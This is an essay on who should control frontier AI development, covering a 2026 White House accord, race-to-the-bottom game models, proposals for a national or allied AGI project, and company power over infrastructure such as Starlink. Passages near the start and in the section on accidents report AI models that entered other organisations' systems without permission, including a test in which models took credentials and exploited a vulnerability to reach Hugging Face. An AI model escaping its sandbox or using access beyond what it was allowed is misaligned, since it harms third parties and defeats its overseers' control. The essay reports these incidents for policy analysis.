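On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the federal policy closest to this view. The title follows an order he signed the same day, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord to a series of accidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

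The signatories made four commitments. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on dates for those commitments, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | What the company does | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
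| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assesses independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversees the controls and receives reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. The Accord also leaves many of the details to them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree standards, but under the December dates the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Unless the companies finish the standards early, an auditor who starts on time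 will have little to measure them against.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the regular meetings could cause antitrust trouble. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development. The firm also points out that the Biden administration obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023, when models were much less powerful.

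Supporters can reply that voluntary promises are quicker than laws. The companies agreed to have auditors within about three months of signing, while Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas. However, Illinois already requires safety audits, so companies may eventually face legal duties anyway. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

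The government also reviews some advanced models before release, under an order that Trump signed in June 2026. Companies' participation is again voluntary. Officials finished the review framework by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* found that leading developers had not seen the details before a briefing that month. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish them. A company outside the briefing would have had to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms.

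### Who pays for accidents and theft

A company has less reason to prevent losses that fall on others than losses it bears itself. If its model breaks into another firm's computers, that firm bears much of the damage. If a foreign government steals its model weights, the company may lose sales, but the United States may also lose a military advantage that the company's accounts never included. Critics therefore expect private developers to spend less on safety and security than the public would want.

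An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how this can happen. The company was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models had gone rogue, because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Their account fits the critics' argument well, because OpenAI's mistakes led to an intrusion at another company.

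Defenders of private development reply that companies causing harm face lawsuits, lose customers and may have to pause profitable work. They add that regulators could require any developer to isolate tests carefully, without the government owning the models. State control also doesn't reliably prevent theft, since Soviet spies obtained the design of an atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project despite security much stricter than an ordinary company's.

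Lawsuits work only if the victim can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay. No court could compensate the country for a lost military lead, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to protect model weights. This is a good argument for binding security rules, but it doesn't show that the government should also choose what companies build.

### The race with China as a reason to avoid rules

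Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments and companies use competition between countries as an excuse for having few rules. In their reasoning, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a country should avoid rules that slow its developers because each month of extra speed does more for national security than the rules could. OpenAI, for example, used the argument in 2025 when it told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Each country can then point to the other's lack of rules to justify having few of its own, and both become less safe.

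Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, then sets out three conditions for deregulation to help a country win it. First, the lead would have to last, but he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, rules would have to slow innovation badly. His evidence against this comes largely from research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness and some encouragement to invent cleaner technology. Third, the extra speed would have to make the country safer overall. Abiri thinks it would make the country less safe, by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually by producing systems that people can't control.

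The 2% figure understates the American lead in some military skills. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, in a test of 41 recent software vulnerabilities, the best closed models could run any code on the target system in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never could. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. A lead of this size may be useful to the American armed forces, but it doesn't keep the capability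 away from others.

Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules is harder to apply to AI, because research on pollution rules doesn't show how much it costs to test a frontier model. He is also defending clear, well-designed rules, which legislators may not write. In its December 2025 order, the administration objected especially to the many different state laws, and a single federal law would meet that complaint without removing protections. American rules also would not bind Chinese developers, but some of the safeguards Abiri wants, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would protect a country whatever its rivals did.

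The Accord partly supports his view. The administration asked for safety controls despite competition with China, but they stayed voluntary. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials tasked with keeping the United States in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

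### Dependence on investors

Private leadership also lasts only as long as investors keep funding it, and a developer must pay for its next model before it knows what that model will earn. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most commercial frontier developers have more debt, relative to their income, than almost any other industry would tolerate. They also cite a Google memo, leaked in 2023, which warned that AI developers had "no moat", or nothing lasting to stop a rival from overtaking them. The rapid changes at the top of Epoch AI's index fit that warning. Open-weight models make it harder for developers to earn back what they spend, since customers may not pay much for a closed model if they can run a comparable one themselves.

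Investors are therefore paying a great deal for leads that usually last a few weeks. If they lost confidence in one developer, they might well reconsider the others. This would also hurt cloud companies such as Oracle that have signed large contracts with developers. A government that had left the technology to the market could then have several suppliers in trouble at the same time.

But a crash wouldn't destroy what the companies had already built. When many telecommunications firms failed in the early 2000s, other companies bought their fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for years. The same could happen with data centres and model weights, and businesses that had learned to use AI would keep much of the economic benefit that Ding describes. Google and Microsoft could also rely on their older businesses. Government funding can fall too, as federal research contracts have since the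 1960s.

The comparison with cables is limited because AI chips become outdated much sooner and good researchers can leave, perhaps for another country. A developer's failure would be a more immediate problem for the armed forces if they had built their software around its model, because someone would have to keep that model running. They could reduce the risk by using several suppliers, or by requiring each one to leave a copy of its weights with a third party in case it failed. Developers might resist the second idea because extra copies would make the weights easier to steal.

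## The case for state direction of frontier AI

Supporters of state direction worry more about a developer succeeding than going bankrupt, because they expect AI to become powerful enough to decide which countries can dominate others. They argue that a private company should not choose how well to guard such a system, when to build it or who may use it. The American government already applies this rule to nuclear weapons, letting companies make many of the parts but not own a finished warhead.

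Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state direction in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected developers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people, within a few years. He thought these systems could then do AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. At that point, he thought, a lead of a few months could decide a war.

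Aschenbrenner doubted that companies could keep such a system from being stolen. A company can't easily vet its researchers as strictly as an intelligence agency does, watch them constantly or defend a data centre against attack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives his concern some support, citing a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. No AI company had then reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top two would protect against a determined foreign state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier developers. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a thief would need to steal from only one developer.

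Aschenbrenner also argued that a chief executive in command of a superintelligent system might have enough power to overthrow the government. Courts, Congress and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have limited the government's power for centuries, but no constitution limits what a chief executive can do. Aschenbrenner added that AI companies' special governance arrangements had collapsed at their first test. He apparently meant OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

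Aschenbrenner's argument about timing is the hardest for defenders of private development to answer. Suppose tests on a new system give worrying but unclear results, and a three-month delay would help researchers understand them. A company that stops may lose its place to a competitor that doesn't, while a single national project could use part of the country's lead to investigate. A law could also order every company to stop, but he thought ordinary regulation would be too slow if the situation changed every week.

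He presented this mainly as a forecast. He wrote that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government AGI project, perhaps after an alarming demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies. The leading developers would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect the government to do this well. Its first committee on the atomic bomb gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt.

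The years he named are only now arriving. The Genesis Mission and the White House Accord, the administration's most prominent AI initiatives, both let companies decide what to train. His case also depends on superintelligence coming soon and giving its owner a sudden advantage. Otherwise, the risk of theft is still a reason for strict security rules, but the arguments about command and timing are much weaker.

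### Two proposals

In its top recommendation in November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (The Washington Times, 2024). According to MeriTalk, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a DX rating, its highest priority for orders from suppliers, and wanted agencies to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies.

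Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch. The Manhattan Project also used contractors, but the government owned the factories and the bombs. A long-term contract doesn't by itself give officials the finished system or the power to stop work on it.

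In a paper dated September 2024 and posted publicly in July 2025, Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States build frontier AI in partnership with companies and friendly democracies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with money and parts from several allied countries. The American government would make the final decisions, but the allies could object or withdraw. They would have some influence because the United States needs them. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips.

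The partnership would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train one frontier model on them as a pilot. If that went well, it would build larger data centres and then absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by temporarily becoming the only buyer allowed to have the best chips. Later it could use its records of training and testing to reassure rival countries and reach agreements with them.

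Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. A purely national project comes first only on security, and he ranks it below private companies at avoiding an arms race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. These are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. But they show that someone can accept much of Aschenbrenner's case against companies and still think an American government project would be worse in some important ways.

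### Five forms of state-led project

A state-led project is one in which the government decides when development starts and stops, and acquires the result. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, used this definition in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, its May 2025 account of a forecasting workshop. Under it, a president who could halt a company's training run but never received the model would not be leading a project, nor would a government that received a copy of every militarily useful model but had no say in its development.

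The institute divided state-led projects into five forms and asked 11 people to estimate the chance of each. The table gives their average estimates and some of their reasons.

| Form | How it would work | Average estimate | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Officials coordinate two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% | The government could use several companies' talent without picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
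| Single contractor | One company willingly signs a contract to build the system | 9% | The company would get money for work it already wants to do | Officials would have to choose one company |
| Government laboratory | A government laboratory does the work from start to finish | 4% | Officials could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in compute and talent |
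| Nationalisation | A company starts the work, and a government laboratory takes over and finishes it | 4% | A sudden disaster could make officials act quickly | The public and business would probably oppose it, and staff might resign |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces a company to build the system | 3% | A military rival's breakthrough could demand a quick response | Companies are already trying to build it |

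The Manhattan Project was a consortium, while Lockheed Martin's work on fighter jets is an example of the single-contractor form. The boundaries between the forms are less clear than the table suggests. A company that willingly signs a contract still counts as a contractor if officials later use their legal powers to make it put the government's order first. The institute found no case of nationalisation, as it defined the term, in the American technologies it studied. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition.

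### How likely a state-led project is

Six of the participants were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy with experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and AI companies. They met online for three hours. Each gave an estimate privately, then saw the others' estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave a final answer. The organisers averaged the answers and did not ask the group to agree.

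The participants had to assume that an American developer would be the first to build a system that makes AI research ten times faster, and would do so by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a state-led project would build it. Policy experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%, so they were very uncertain.

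The 34% forecast leaves out some ways the government could take control of frontier AI. Development would still count as private if officials acquired the system after a company had finished it, or started their own project a year later. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a finished system than to lead its development. Others thought it would move too slowly or would prefer to support companies. Those who expected a government project mostly cited competition with China.

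The institute also showed the participants how often the government had led similar projects in the past. It sorted 35 American innovations into five classes. The government had led 23% of important AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects and 78% of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of GDP. A statistical tool that treated all five classes as equally relevant gave a 59% chance of a state-led project, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data.

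Frontier AI could reasonably go into any of the five classes. The government will probably stay out if frontier AI mainly resembles earlier AI, and will probably lead if it mainly resembles the Apollo programme. Forecasters can't determine from history which comparison to use. The classes are also small, so reclassifying one technology can move a class's rate by about ten percentage points.

A separate count of 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023 found that the US government had controlled 28% of them. It included the Standard Model of particle physics and nanotechnology, which the institute left out because the work was international. Including technologies developed partly or wholly abroad lowers the US government's share, so the institute's list better suits a question about an American developer. The separate count also defined control differently, as the government's ability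 to make at least half of the important decisions about development and use.

Who controlled an invention is also a matter of judgement. That count classed the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, but during the Second World War the military was the main customer for American aircraft. In the same count, government control was more common in wartime and the Cold War (35%) than in peacetime (19%), and more common among projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars today (38%) than among cheaper ones (24%). Both patterns point towards government involvement in frontier AI, though with so few cases either could be due to chance.

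### What a Manhattan-sized project would cost today

The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, which takes the figure from Aschenbrenner. That share was worth about $100 billion when the article was published. American GDP is now roughly $32 trillion a year, so the same share would be nearly $130 billion. The share of GDP measures the country's effort better than the original budgets adjusted for inflation, which would be much smaller sums because the economy has grown far faster than prices.

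| Spending in one year | Amount | Compared with a Manhattan-sized peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, unclassified, fiscal 2025 | About $4.2 billion | About one thirtieth |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | About $16 billion | About one eighth |
| Manhattan or Apollo peak year, at today's GDP | Nearly $130 billion | 1 |
| Capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion | Between five and six times |

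A government effort as large as Apollo could therefore pay for far more compute than OpenAI bought in 2025. It would still spend much less than the four companies, although some of their spending goes on other things. This weakens one argument for state direction. Belfield expected a leading data centre to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and thought a trillion-dollar one would probably be too expensive for any company. The four companies' combined spending doesn't show that one of them could afford it alone, but companies have spent more than he had reason to expect.

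The figures also make a consortium more realistic than a government laboratory. A laboratory would need a great many new chips and buildings, while a consortium could use companies' existing data centres. One workshop participant suggested that a consortium might need coordination more than public money. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions, which would be a much larger effort than the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

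### Would fewer racers be safer?

Supporters of a single project also argue that developers take fewer risks when they have fewer rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of the *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad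 as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and a disaster is now more likely in those cases, so it loses ε/*n*.

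The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further cut equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety (*s* = 1) if that number is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. When μ and *e* are both 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to teams with the maximum enmity of 1. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

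| What teams know | μ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own capability | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 2 | 42% | 67% |

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the model suggests that competition can make even careful teams take large risks, and that this gets worse when cutting corners is a good way to win. Adding rivals can sometimes lower the risk. If μ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

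Merging the American developers would not end the race, because China would still be in it. The number of teams might fall from five to two, but the enmity between them might grow. In the simplest version of the model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.4. If American companies mind one another's success much less than Washington and Beijing would mind each other's, a national project could remove most of the racers without making the race any safer.

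The model also has only one winner and one finish. *IAEA Solution* (2022) criticises this kind of race model for being static and having a known endpoint. Real developers have overtaken one another many times, and they can change their precautions after each release. In the game in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before competing with it. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. This supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about relying on a well-meaning company, but a well-meaning government with a foreign rival would face the same pressure.

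### Why a state race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both are true, a government race is a terrible idea.

If the United States were about to gain the power to defeat China's nuclear forces, China's leaders would have a strong reason to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. They could also steal the technology to keep up, but better security would make theft harder and leave China with fewer alternatives to an attack. China wouldn't have this reason to attack if it didn't understand what was happening, but then the United States would have no need to race. Washington could try to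 hide the project, but the size of the data centres would make that very difficult. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The second danger is that people could lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if the case for racing is right. A decisive advantage would require AI to improve so fast that rivals couldn't catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly so that it can slow down when necessary. The project could do that only if it were far enough ahead, but a large lead would also frighten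 China most.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The table shows the made-up payoffs they use to illustrate this, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

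The table here swaps the paper's two uneven cells to match the explanation in its text. Read in the usual order, the printed cells would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country did, which doesn't fit that explanation. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. Inspections would therefore not need to be perfect, because each side would need only modest confidence that the other was holding back.

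The result depends on the payoff for winning alone. If it were 8 instead of 2, holding back would make sense for the United States only if it thought there was at least a one in three chance that China would do the same. At 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would be much harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman choose a low payoff because they think the winner would probably face war, a system it couldn't control or the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely would choose a higher one.

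They believe inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They acknowledge that this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites. Verification would also be difficult because companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or some way of monitoring the chips, which companies and governments might refuse.

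Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on building superintelligence. Their argument doesn't support leaving companies in charge. China would have the same reason to fear an American company about to build superintelligence as it would to fear the American government, and no company could sign a treaty on its country's behalf. Each government would need enough power over its own developers to make them stop, though it wouldn't need to build anything itself.

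### Who would control the project

The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies could also be used against Americans, even if the United States won the race and kept control of the system. Whoever ran the project, whether officials, military officers or a company's managers, would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to make the project fast and secret, leaving Congress and the public little time to decide how to limit it.

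Aschenbrenner replies that private development has the same problem, with fewer safeguards. The American armed forces could already seize power by force, but laws, elections and a habit of obeying the constitution have prevented it. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But an AI system might not refuse an illegal order, as soldiers can, unless its developers had trained it to. The people giving the orders might also control that training.

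Competition between companies offers some protection, because a president who wants to misuse AI has to persuade or force several organisations, and their employees can object or leave. A single project would remove most of that protection, but it would also remove the risk that one company became too powerful for the government to control. Which danger is greater depends partly on how far ahead the best system would be. If several companies have similar models, no chief executive is close to the power that Aschenbrenner fears, and merging the companies could create the concentration of power he wants to prevent.

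Allies could provide another check, which is one reason Belfield prefers a partnership. A president would find it harder to start a dangerous training run in secret if other governments had to know about it. But in Belfield's plan the United States would still make the final decisions, and the allies' main power would be to leave. That power would matter a lot while the project still needed their chips, but much less after it had built a superintelligence.

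In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out what such a project would need, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. Technical experts would sit on a board with legal power to block the training of new models. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who objected on safety grounds could have a representative argue the case anonymously. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a Cold War system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

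Most of these safeguards would also be useful in a private company, and several could be written into law without a government project. The board matters most for limiting the concentration of power. Congress could give it a veto, but a president who wanted to ignore it would still command the people guarding the weights.

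## The case that companies have become powers in their own right

Some political scientists doubt that the American government could take charge of frontier AI if it chose to, though supporters of private development and supporters of state direction both assume it could. These political scientists think a few technology companies already make decisions that governments used to make, and they worry about companies that work closely with the state as well as those that defy it.

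The best-known version comes from Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. His 2021 *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* argued that the largest technology companies have a kind of sovereignty over digital space, because they own it, write its rules and decide who may enter. His main example was the response to the attack on the US Capitol that January. Without orders from any court or official, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. Older firms such as the East India Company also had great political influence, but in his view they worked through governments and in physical territory.

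He sorted technology companies by what they wanted. Globalists want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere. Nationalists also sell abroad but serve their home government's interests. Techno-utopians have charismatic founders who expect to take over much of the state's work. His three possible futures roughly match these types:

- Companies replace governments as the main authorities in a single global digital economy.
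- Governments regain control, and the digital world splits into rival spheres in a technological cold war.
- The state itself weakens, and technology companies lead the order that replaces it.

He expected governments to resist. Servers, staff and money are all in some country's territory, where its laws apply.

Bremmer concluded in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) that the outcome was messier than any of the three scenarios. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips, and China had brought its technology companies under tight control. But some of the American founders he had called techno-utopians had stopped trying to escape the state and set out to capture it. Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over federal agencies. One reason for the change is that companies can't develop AI on this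 scale without state support. Bremmer fears that the state and the technology companies will fuse, and that public institutions will serve the commercial and political aims of a few unaccountable technology leaders.

Later events weaken both examples. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube let Trump back, and in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban. Musk left his government post in May 2025, and within days he and Trump were quarrelling in public. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Neither man carried out his threat. Each depended on what the other controlled, but that is a weaker connection than fusion.

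### How control of technology leads to blocs

In *Digital Disintegration* (2025), Stephen Weymouth of Georgetown University explains in more detail where this power comes from and how governments respond to it. He starts with what every AI developer needs. Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC does about 65% of the world's contract chip manufacturing. A few companies rent out computing capacity, and a few others train the leading models.

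Companies that control the technical foundations of a technology can decide who may use it, which is called infrastructural power. They can exercise this power without lobbying anyone. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so Nvidia's decisions about CUDA work like rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's terms of use likewise apply wherever it has customers.

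International institutions can do little about these companies' power because their rules apply to governments. Trade law limits how far a country may block imports but gives nobody a way to stop a company from refusing service. Tax rules assume that companies earn their profits where they make their goods. Governments also cannot make up for their lost authority with spending, as they might for workers whose jobs have moved abroad.

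Governments therefore try to take control more directly. They can act alone, through export controls, bans on foreign platforms and rules on where companies store data. But chips, energy, money and skilled people are spread across different countries, so even powerful governments need partners. They form "techno-blocs", selective alliances that include companies as well as states. The companies get customers, resources and stable rules, while the governments get the technology and some control over it. The table gives Weymouth's main examples.

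| Government | What it brings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Control over exports of chips | Limits on China's access to advanced chips, coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan |
| China | Authority over its companies at home and cheap digital infrastructure abroad | 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries |
| United Arab Emirates | Money and low-cost energy | A large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, in return for adopting American security standards |
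| European Union | Access to its market | The AI Act, which covers any company offering AI to users in the EU |

He calls the companies "digital warlords" because states can try to contain them or win them over but can't fully control them. The label fits some companies better than others. He includes the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, yet also describes how Beijing makes its technology companies follow national priorities.

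It is also unclear how much the power of companies caused the blocs. Washington aimed its October 2022 chip controls at China, and Nvidia lost sales because of them. Rivalry with China would explain the controls even if Nvidia had ten equal competitors. But concentration helps explain why the controls could work, since officials can restrict a product more easily when only a few companies make it. A company's infrastructural power can therefore become its government's power if the government can give it orders.

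### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is the usual example of a company affecting a conflict between states because of the role its satellite internet service, Starlink, played in the war in Ukraine. SpaceX owned the satellites and the software that determined where the service worked, so Ukraine's dishes were useless wherever SpaceX turned off coverage.

As Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for help. Musk replied within hours that Starlink was active there, and the first dishes soon arrived. Ukrainian units came to rely on Starlink to communicate, operate drones and direct artillery. SpaceX donated some of the equipment and service, but governments, including those of the United States and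 Poland, paid for much of it.

Musk then had to decide how Ukraine could use the service. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon it couldn't keep paying its share, but a month later Musk said it would continue anyway. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said SpaceX had never intended Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using it to control drones.

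Elon Musk's most disputed decision about Starlink concerned Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. In Bremmer's account, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage there so that naval drones could attack Russian ships, and he refused because he feared escalation, even when the Pentagon tried to change his mind. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally made the more serious claim that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage as the drones approached. Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that he had only turned down an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson then corrected his account.

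Disabling a customer's weapons during an attack would be a much greater intervention than declining to expand a service. Musk said that American sanctions had kept Starlink off in Crimea, and that he would have switched it on if President Biden had ordered him to. If so, the government could have made the decision but left it to him. In July 2025, a news investigation reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown over part of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

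In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. That September the US Space Force gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments. Isaacson writes that the military worked out the terms for Ukraine and that the government could decide how to use Starshield. For more than a year, a private owner had made choices that affected military operations, and Washington regained some of that control through these contracts.

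Ukraine did not gain control of its Starlink service. In February 2025, according to press reports that Musk denied, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. The next month Poland's foreign minister said his country, which was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's subscriptions, would look for another supplier if SpaceX proved unreliable.

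### Companies on the world stage in 2026

By 2026 the leaders of several AI companies were asking governments to take more control, which a company competing with states for authority would not normally do. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says they wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) names among the signatories Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total soon passed 1,200, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

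They wanted Washington's help because each company feared losing ground if it slowed down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this position to the prisoner's dilemma. A government can change that by making the same rule for all its companies, though it would still have to deal with foreign ones.

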